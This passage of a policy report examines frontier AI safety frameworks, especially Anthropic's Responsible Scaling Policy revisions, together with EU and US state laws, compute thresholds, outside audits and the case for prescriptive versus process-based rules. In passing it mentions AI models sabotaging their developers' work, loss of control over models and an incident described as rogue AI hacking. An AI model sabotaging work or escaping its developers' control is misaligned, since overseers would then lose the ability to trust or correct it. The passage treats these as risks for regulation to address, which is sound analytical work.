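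The replacements can fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that a Claude model had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The model took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. NIST was still evaluating HAWK, and no production systems were affected. A regulator that had already named HAWK as a replacement would have had to withdraw it.

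A law on weight security could therefore make encryption a permanent duty and let an agency change the approved algorithms at short notice, under emergency powers like TSA's. It would have to give developers years of warning before requiring a shielded building.

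## Frontier safety frameworks and the laws that require them

Encryption works the same way whether a model is dangerous or harmless, so a rule requiring it is much easier to write in advance than one specifying which models are dangerous and what their developers should do about them. Developers have mostly answered those questions themselves in frontier safety frameworks, which the European Union and three American states now legally require. The laws are largely process-based. There is some evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks, but none of it measures harm.

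### From a dangerous ability to a release decision

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. A framework usually sets a capability threshold, followed by tests, safeguards and then a decision about release. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

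The company then has to find out whether its model has reached that point. Testers can start with exam-style questions about laboratory work, which are quick. A slower and better test gives novices a task in a real laboratory and compares those who have the model's help with those who don't. Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability. A model that solves a task on 20% of its attempts will probably fail if they let it try once, but with ten independent attempts its chance of at least one success is

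1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Careless testing therefore makes a model look safer than it is.

If the model is over the threshold, or the company can't rule that out, it needs stronger safeguards. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. It also vets the users it exempts from screening, pays outsiders who find ways around the screening, and adds controls against theft of the model's weights. Finally, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide and then inform the board.

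Of these steps, only the safeguards resemble a list of controls. People can interpret the description of a threshold in different ways, and the company that wants to sell the model judges whether to release it.

### Fixed commitments, 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's policy relied on if-then commitments. If a model reached a given level of capability, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If it couldn't put them in place in time, it would pause. The policy defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, but Anthropic (2026) says the company deliberately left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

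The policy also set exact rules for testing. Anthropic had to test again every three months, or sooner if effective compute (the amount of computation, adjusted for gains in efficiency) had grown fourfold. The tests also needed a sixfold safety buffer. If a dangerous ability would appear at 600 units of effective compute, for example, the tests should raise an alarm for any model at 100 units or more. If they raised no alarm at 99 units, Anthropic would have to test again by 396, well before 600.

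After a year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and found four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced some of the specified test tasks without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because Anthropic could not confidently predict a buffer with its methods. The company judged the risk minimal in every case, which seems fair for the three-day delay. The weak tests matter more, because they could have missed the abilities the policy was meant to catch.

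Anthropic's main remedy was to loosen the rules. The October 2024 version allowed six months between tests, replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates, and replaced detailed ASL-3 safeguards with broader standards. At the same time, Anthropic published a non-binding list of planned security controls, such as requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights.

Anthropic said that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance, and that specific methods could become outdated when researchers found new ones. Critics of prescriptive requirements usually make the same argument, and Anthropic had some evidence for it, since it was rewriting rules that were barely a year old. But Anthropic also had to follow those rules, so outsiders could not easily tell whether it changed a requirement because it was outdated or because it was inconvenient.

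A change to Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 raised the same doubt. It had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning expert employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It argued that few employees could steal the weights, and that criminals were more likely to get dangerous help by jailbreaking the public product. That may be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet in the month Anthropic first applied it.

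### The 2026 rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced most of this structure, partly because the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear too. More powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

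The threshold for automating research caused similar trouble. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one. Despite the ambiguity, Anthropic had by then published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, but the new policy no longer required it to make such a case the next time.

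Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the higher safety levels alone. ASL-3 had been affordable, but RAND had called its own top security level "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development and the world might end up less safe.

The current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones. For the industry, it only recommends security at roughly RAND's SL4, which should stop most operations by intelligence agencies.

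Anthropic no longer lists the controls that future models will need, because it found such lists "overly rigid". It recommends instead that a developer make a strong argument that its model won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic concedes that companies may disagree about what makes a good argument, and thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

Anthropic now publishes two new kinds of document. One of them, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals for security and safety research. Anthropic grades its progress in public but does not treat the goals as hard commitments. By April 2026 it had met two of them, by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Both steps are useful, but neither shows that a model has become safer.

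Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the dangers Anthropic sees in its models, the safeguards it uses, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. They also cover models that only Anthropic's staff can use, if those models add significantly to the risk from AI sabotage or automated research.

An outside expert must review a Risk Report only if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and its public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Company leaders normally decide whether each condition is met. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to be independent of its investors, can also ask for a review.

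Much therefore depends on the research threshold, which Anthropic revised in April and again in July. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year.

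Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without help from AI, but stays at ninefold with it. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what would have happened, since a ninefold gain equals two threefold gains (3 × 3 = 9). Under the July wording this doesn't count, because progress isn't speeding up. This is defensible if the danger is runaway acceleration, but it means AI could do a large share of Anthropic's research without triggering a compulsory outside review.

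### The promise to pause

Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, at first worried mainly about the loss of the pause commitment. A public promise makes it harder to release a model without proper safeguards, because breaking it would cause an outcry. A Risk Report that admits to high risk and still justifies release will not cause the same outcry. They also fear that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will copy the retreat but not the new reporting.

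Williams and Freund came to see the rewrite more favourably, partly because the old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version also let Anthropic loosen them if any competitor was on track to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause.

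The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or a halt. Coglianese and Lazer warned of this kind of avoidance. Softer consequences reduce that incentive, but they also make an honest finding less useful unless a regulator or competitor acts on it.

The disagreement is mostly about what Anthropic would have done under the old policy. If it would have used the escape clause, it is better off admitting this than keeping a promise it didn't intend to honour. If fear of embarrassment would have forced a pause, or faster work on safeguards, the public has lost some protection. Anthropic credits the old commitments with pushing it to build better classifiers, which gives the critics some support.

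Williams and Freund add that companies should campaign harder for regulation if they think only collective action will work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed principles for AI laws, including compulsory risk assessments and audits, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow a similar sequence from thresholds to safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two thresholds for each danger. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Like Anthropic, OpenAI kept the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind pairs its thresholds with recommended levels of security. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) found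 that the companies differ more in who makes the decisions. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, overseen by a committee of its board, while Google has an AGI Safety Council. OpenAI also provides for outside tests of its models and safeguards, and discloses some results when a model passes a high-risk threshold, but can redact them.

### Outside review in practice

Anthropic's policy requires a yearly outside check on whether the company followed its own procedures. The reviewer does not assess whether Anthropic's models are safe. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has done something closer to a safety review. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR got extensive access to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

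METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. The agreement let METR disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know that outsiders have seen important evidence, but they can't check the reasoning.

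This is still more than a customer learns from an ISO certificate. But access to the hidden evidence did not settle the question, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers on both sides were unsure which was right. A government inspector with less experience of AI research would have found it even harder to interpret.

Anthropic has announced plans to go further. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes placing evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access like that of its own risk teams. They would verify safety practices and report incidents.

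### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models four extra duties: to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The Act leaves most of the practical detail to the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties in some other way.

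California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the idea behind the law as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while letting government bodies verify their claims. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is close to California's law because its drafters removed several stricter provisions. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these two laws with the third state statute, Illinois's SB 315, which also requires outside evaluation.

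The table draws mainly on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

| Duty and type | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework (process-based) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce severe risks (process-based) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
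| Protect model weights | Outcome-based, with named measures as the default | Process-based | Process-based | Process-based |
| Use an outside evaluator (prescriptive) | Yes, with exceptions | Only disclose whether it used one | Only disclose whether it used one | Yes |
| Report serious incidents by a deadline (prescriptive) | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger |
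| Protect whistleblowers (prescriptive) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who checks | European AI Office | Attorney general; the state emergency office receives reports | Attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator | Outside evaluators |

A developer can replace the Code's named security measures with its own if they achieve the same objective, as with the customized approach in PCI DSS.

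Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, about the smallest that California's law fully covers.

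California can also penalize a developer for breaking its own framework. DHS could similarly penalize chemical plants that ignored their security plans, but it had to approve each plan first. No Californian official has to approve a framework, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. This lets it set ambitious goals in its main, best-known policy without making every missed goal a violation, but a court might never enforce that policy.

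The American laws cover a limited list of dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and, in most of the laws, loss of control over a model. The harm must also reach about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU adds risks such as large-scale manipulation. A developer could comply in California without any plan for a danger outside the list, as the fertiliser store at West did for ammonium nitrate.

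Compulsory evaluation also needs people who can do it. CSIS reports that lawmakers added outside audits to the California and New York bills at various stages and then removed them, in New York after fierce opposition. Companies can reasonably say that the AI auditing profession barely exists, and Anthropic calls its own external reviews an experiment for that reason. According to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, California lawmakers have passed a scheme to certify independent AI auditors, but its register need not be fully running until January 2029. Under the EU Code, a developer can skip the outside evaluator if it cannot find a qualified one, or if the new model is similar enough to one already known to be safe.

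### Washington's approach

Congress had passed no comparable law by June 2026, and the Trump administration has mostly tried to restrain the states. In December 2025 the president ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override state AI laws.

The administration became more worried about dangerous models in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to a model called Mythos that could find thousands of software flaws on its own. Kevin Hassett, the head of the National Economic Council, said officials were considering an order to ensure that such models were "proven safe" before release. The order that followed in June set up only a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access to their models. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation now has testing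 agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

On 12 June the government went further, according to CSIS, and issued an export-control directive that blocked people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. The state laws in the table mainly require plans and reports, whereas this order cut off users directly. But a directive about two named models gives other developers little idea of what would bring the same treatment. Unless the government publishes its criteria, they cannot prepare the right safeguards in advance, which a capability threshold would let them do.

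Mythos also exposed a gap in Anthropic's framework. The February rewrite had removed the policy's references to cyber operations, without explanation according to Williams and Freund, and the July version still has no separate threshold for them. The company restricted Mythos anyway, which speaks well of its judgement, but the framework did not require it to.

### The 10²⁶ trigger

California's law applies in full to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). New York adopted the same test. The 10²⁶ figure comes from an order that President Biden signed in 2023.

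California counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward, usually after the model has learned from a large body of text. Suppose the first run takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations and reinforcement learning takes another 5 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the law covers the model. If reinforcement learning took only 3 × 10²⁵, the total would be 9 × 10²⁵ and the law would not cover the model.

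The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is ten times lower, at 10²⁵. The EU also counts computation used to generate training data, which California's definition does not mention. This difference matters if a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives data on how the company's models have improved. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), relays a later clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. If so, Anthropic counted roughly the stages that California counts, and most of the year's Claude models are probably not "frontier models" under the state's law, though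 some of them advanced the state of the art.

Anthropic is probably still a covered developer, because one model above the threshold is enough. A commenter in the same thread guesses that Mythos and Fable used more than 10²⁶ operations and that several of the company's Opus models used less. If so, California would require Anthropic to have a framework, but its duties to publish a report on a new model and to report incidents would apply only to the larger models. A company that kept every model below the threshold would have none of these duties, however capable its models were.

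Nobody outside the companies can easily check how much computation went into a model. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about 15 between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The three largest dated from 2025, and developers had released more capable models since. Either those newer models needed less computation or Epoch lacked the information to place them.

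California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised this problem in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, warning that smaller models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ threshold. Its drafters had considered letting the attorney general propose rules for smaller developers but dropped the idea.

The European AI Office can designate a model below the EU threshold as posing a systemic risk, which makes the model subject to the strictest duties. In California, the technology department must recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. California's operation count is one of the few prescriptive parts of a flexible law, and it was out of date within 15 months of the governor signing the law.

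### Compliance so far

These laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record. Most of the available evidence is about what companies have written down.

Ziosi and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, and several related standards. The frameworks were more specific about AI. They listed particular dangers, specified when to test for them and sometimes provided for outside testing, which the ISO standards rarely mention. ISO reviews its standards about every five years, so they are unlikely to keep pace with models that change within months.

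The standards defined risk better than the companies' frameworks did. ISO's approach combines severity with likelihood, while a capability threshold usually describes only what a model can do. Suppose two models could give the same help with a biological weapon, but one is open to 100 million people and the other to 200 vetted researchers. Both cross the same threshold, but a would-be attacker is far more likely to get help from the first. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often did not explain why they had chosen their thresholds or how test results translated into risk. Most frameworks were also vague about the staff and money that ISO expects managers to provide.

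These findings are about the quality of the documents and don't show whether employees follow them. CSIS cites two scorecards that look at companies' conduct more directly. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, only three of seven firms reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Another project graded companies on the safety commitments they made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Anthropic got a B−, and the other leading developers got a C or worse. Such scores depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a firm that tests carefully but discloses little may score badly.

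Employees might know more than any scorecard shows, but California's whistleblower protection for them is narrow. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people the law covers. The final text mainly protects staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. An ordinary engineer who noticed that a team had skipped a test might not be protected.

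Mandatory incident reports could eventually provide evidence on harm, much as compulsory injury records did for workplace safety. California's reporting requirement will miss many incidents. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not apply to a hacking incident involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake.

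Thefts of model weights could also go unreported. A developer in California must report a theft if it leads to death or injury, but a thief might keep the weights for months before anyone is hurt. The EU Code requires a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, so European officials are more likely to hear of a theft while there is still time to warn people.

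## Which approach can keep up with AI: the arguments

The laws in Europe and three American states mostly require developers to manage their own risks. Supporters of this approach argue that AI varies too much and changes too quickly for anyone to write the right safeguards into law. Their argument is good for the models themselves but weaker for the security around them. Their proposals also need someone outside the company who can tell a good plan from a bad one, and recent evidence suggests that even experts find this hard.

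### Too varied for a fixed list

Coglianese and Crum begin by pointing out how varied AI is. A rule covers a class of things, so it works best when those things are alike and cause problems for reasons the regulator understands. AI tools recommend films, screen patients for cancer and drive cars. Even two tools with the same purpose can differ in design, training data and training settings, and any of these differences may change how the tools behave.

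The harms vary just as much. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving car's software detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before the car killed her, but failed to identify her as a pedestrian. A London coroner found that social media, which had recommended posts about self-harm to a 14-year-old girl, contributed to her suicide. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that favoured men because it was trained on the records of mostly male applicants. A safeguard against any one of these harms would not prevent the other two.

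Coglianese and Crum add that AI keeps changing and that developers know more about it than regulators do, so a regulator who prescribes safeguards in advance may choose the wrong ones. For example, if a law banned developers from using race as an input, a model could still discriminate by postcode, and the ban might stop its developer from checking for this. They think narrow outcome-based rules would often fail too, because a general-purpose model can produce too many kinds of harmful output to list or monitor. These are roughly the conditions under which Coglianese and Lazer expected process-based rules to do best.

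They would instead require developers to look for possible failures, test for them, act on the results and keep records that an auditor can read. They suggest that an outside reviewer in the Arizona case might have asked for more testing at night.

They do allow prescriptive rules when a risk is well specified and the right response is obvious. For example, a rule could require a chatbot to give crisis line details when someone asks how to harm themselves. They would also keep ordinary performance tests for narrow products, such as a car's AI-assisted brakes. The developer would still need a wider risk process to catch risks the specific rules don't cover.

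The argument from variety fits AI as a whole better than it fits frontier AI. A film recommender and a cancer scanner have little in common, but the few frontier developers train broadly similar models, worry about the same catastrophes and keep their weights on similar servers. A regulator responsible only for these developers could generalise more than Coglianese and Crum allow. But their point about change applies more strongly at the frontier than anywhere else, so the case for process-based rules there rests mainly on how fast the technology changes.

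### How fast a rule falls behind

METR measures progress by the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need, with success on half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. Over a given number of months, it therefore grows by a factor of

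2^(months ÷ 3.6)

The PCI Security Standards Council published version 4.0 of PCI DSS in March 2022, and firms had until March 2025 to meet the last of its new requirements. The best public AI models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, and at the current rate that length would double ten times in 36 months, a 1,024-fold increase. If the trend held, models would manage tasks of almost 14 working years by the time a similar standard published now took full effect.

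| Procedure | Time | Growth in task length at the current rate |
|---|---|---|
| A company's risk review, twice a year | 6 months | 3-fold |
| TSA's replacement of its pipeline directive | 12 months | 10-fold |
| PCI DSS 4.0, from publication to full effect | 36 months | 1,000-fold |
| ISO's usual interval between reviews of a standard | 60 months | 100,000-fold |

The larger numbers only serve to compare speeds, since nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. Task length grew from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in 20 months, which implies a doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would grow about 380-fold in 36 months, although METR had moved to harder tasks between the two measurements. Danger also does not rise in proportion to the length of task a model can do. Much of the delay with PCI DSS gave a huge number of shops and banks time to comply, and a handful of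 AI developers would not need that time.

Some controls stay useful even when models change a thousandfold. The CIS Controls barely changed in the three years between versions 8 and 8.1. If two people must approve any access to a model's weights, a lone thief faces the same obstacle however capable the model is. Controls on accounts, doors and staff should last for years, because those things change slowly. Encryption is less predictable, as the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 showed.

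A named test of what a model can do becomes outdated much faster. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the only problem that no AI had solved before, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. The same model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

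A test is saturated when the best models score so well that it can no longer separate them. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR described its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. Epoch has since built a harder mathematics benchmark from 68 notable problems that were still open in August 2026 (Burnham, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*). Researchers can replace a test within months, but a law that names the old one stays the same until the legislature amends it.

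A rule can still work after a test saturates if it uses the test only as a trigger. Suppose developers must add safeguards to any model that scores above 50% on a test of biological knowledge. Once every new model scores 98%, the rule covers them all, which may be what the public wants. But the rule no longer helps anyone decide which of them need stronger safeguards.

The rule would also have to specify how to run the test. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that the foundation behind a puzzle test scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% using the foundation's standard software and at 99.9% using a different adapter. If a law required safeguards for models scoring above 80%, the choice of software would decide whether GPT-6 Astra needed them. A duty to "test with the best current methods" avoids this problem, but it lets the company that wants to sell the model choose the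 method.

### Principles now, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) also favours flexible requirements for frontier AI, but only at first. Legislators would start with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks "to an acceptable level". This duty is outcome-based in form, but nobody can measure the outcome directly, so a developer would comply mostly through a process, such as a good frontier safety framework.

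Under the proposal, regulators and independent experts would also watch closely how developers apply the principle, with powers to demand information and correct bad practice. A developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe enough, before releasing a model. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Governments would meanwhile hire people with the expertise to do this and write more specific rules as good practices became clear.

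Schuett and colleagues also think that different practices need different degrees of detail from the start. The table summarises their view of nine.

| Safety practice | How specific the rule should be | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on models and incidents | Specific | Regulators know what they need to ask |
| Channels for reporting software flaws | Specific for ordinary flaws, less so for AI-specific ones | Schemes that reward people for finding flaws have settled norms |
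| Labels for AI-generated content | Fairly specific | Other fields have standards that developers can adapt |
| Security, including of model weights | In between | Security experts know a lot, but attacks on AI systems are less familiar |
| Capability thresholds and matching safeguards | Broad | Experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Broad | Methods are new, and the best ones differ between models |
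| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Broad | The best techniques keep changing |
| Screening training data | Broad | Nobody fully understands which data create risks |
| Research on AI risks | Broad | Researchers disagree about priorities |

The laws of 2026 fit this table fairly well. They set exact deadlines for reporting incidents and leave developers to decide how to reduce risk. But the American states have mostly adopted the flexible duties without the close oversight, so someone who thinks these laws are too weak can still agree with almost everything Schuett and colleagues wrote.

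American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite order, as they point out. It began with concrete rules written by the government's own experts, and officials later added more principle-based elements. This suggests that the best starting point depends partly on who employs the experts, not only on how new the technology is.

### Seven assumptions, two years on

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their advice and accept that if any of them is wrong, relying more on rules might be better. Most still hold at the end of 2026, but some are weaker than they were.

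They assumed that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that assumption looks even sounder now. After METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, both sides remained unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the study's main estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

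Their assumption that many safety practices are immature still holds for tests for dangerous abilities. It holds less well for security, where RAND's list and the SL5 draft now describe controls in detail. A regulator could therefore write more security rules today than in early 2024.

Schuett and colleagues also assumed that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, because they have the staff, the money and full access to their models. This is mostly right, but it understates what outsiders have contributed. Schuett and colleagues credit METR with the original idea for frontier safety frameworks, and RAND, also outside the industry, developed security levels for model weights.

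Few people would dispute that developers' incentives differ from the public's, since a company that delays a model loses sales while others bear much of the harm from an unsafe one. Schuett and colleagues admit that they don't know which approach this difference favours. Companies may abuse a broad principle, but they may also follow a detailed rule to the letter while ignoring its purpose.

It is less safe than it was to assume that governments lack expertise and access. The American government has testing agreements with five developers, and it learned of the recent cryptographic weaknesses before almost anyone else. It has also begun to act on what it learns. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its blueprint for federal law, that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier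 models on unspecified criteria.

Such decisions also test the assumption that large developers can cope with legal uncertainty. These developers can afford lawyers, but ARI notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a plan for federal legislation, which suggests that they would like clearer rules.

The most doubtful assumption is that regulators can judge a company's practices much more easily than they can write detailed rules. An inspector who could not design a test for biological knowledge can still see that a developer ran none, so the assumption is plausible for obvious failures. It is less plausible when competent people could disagree about whether a plan would work.

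### When experts disagree about a plan

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some data on how often that happens. Baig and colleagues asked experienced AI safety researchers to score model-written research proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared one researcher's preferences with those of the pair that researcher had not talked to.

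Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, little better than chance. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time with preferences that another researcher held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimated agreement on those at 77%. The 77% figure therefore applies to experts who were confident about fairly clear cases.

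Judging a research proposal is not the same as judging a safety framework. An inspector can question the developer and see test results, for example, and these researchers had only a text. But both jobs involve predicting whether a plan will work. Suppose that a framework's adequacy depends on five independent judgements, and that two inspectors agree on each with probability 0.77. Their chance of agreeing on all five is

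0.77⁵ ≈ 0.27

A developer that failed such an inspection could reasonably argue that another inspector would have passed it, whereas two inspectors who read a server's login settings should almost always agree.

A regulator short of experts may not be able to rely on AI instead. The best model in the study, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. Using a model made by one of the companies the regulator was inspecting would also be awkward.

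Baig and colleagues found that discussion helped, partly because some researchers had misread a proposal. A regulator could copy this by having examiners work in pairs and act only on findings they feel sure of. More agreement would make decisions more predictable, though two examiners can talk each other into the same mistake.

These results don't support detailed rules about AI safety methods either. If experts can't agree on whether a safeguard would work, a legislator has little basis for requiring it. The results support prescriptive rules mainly for matters that experts have already settled, such as ordinary access controls.

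### The case for naming more controls

Critics of process-based rules worry that careless developers will be the main ones to use the freedom a vague duty allows, since careful developers would test their models thoroughly under almost any law. A careless developer can call its remaining risk "acceptable", and an official who disagrees has to prove that this judgement was unreasonable. The FTC and HHS turned to named controls partly because they had similar problems with flexible rules.

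Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) proposed that NIST or an industry body write a detailed catalogue of controls for frontier AI. They made the proposal in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Their model was NIST's SP 800-53, which lists about 1,000 security controls in 20 families, and they said that AI had no equivalent.

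Ee and colleagues recommended that developers begin with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary process-based guide, and use the catalogue to fill in the details rather than to replace a risk process. Such a list would also help inspectors, who could ask why a developer had left out a listed control without having to think of the control themselves.

Three years later, RAND and the SL5 Task Force have supplied much of such a catalogue for securing model weights, while NIST has yet to publish a draft of its own. Developers cannot use any of these lists to judge whether their tests for dangerous abilities are good enough, and a catalogue for those tests would be the most useful and the hardest to write.

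*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls more directly for "specific, prescriptive requirements". Five researchers reviewed three guides to responsible AI line by line: NIST's framework, a British data-protection toolkit and a European checklist for trustworthy AI. They looked for advice that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written, and four industry experts checked their findings. The researchers recorded 136 concerns, rated each for likelihood and severity, and calculated that NIST's framework left 69% of the identified risks unaddressed.

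That percentage describes the text of a document, not what happened to anyone who used it. The method is also bound to favour prescriptive standards, because two of the four categories the researchers used for the causes of their concerns, "under-defined process" and "ambiguous specification", are forms of vagueness. A guide that deliberately leaves choices to its users will score badly on both, whether or not they choose well. The researchers also accept that the British and European guides were never meant as security standards, though some organisations use them that way.

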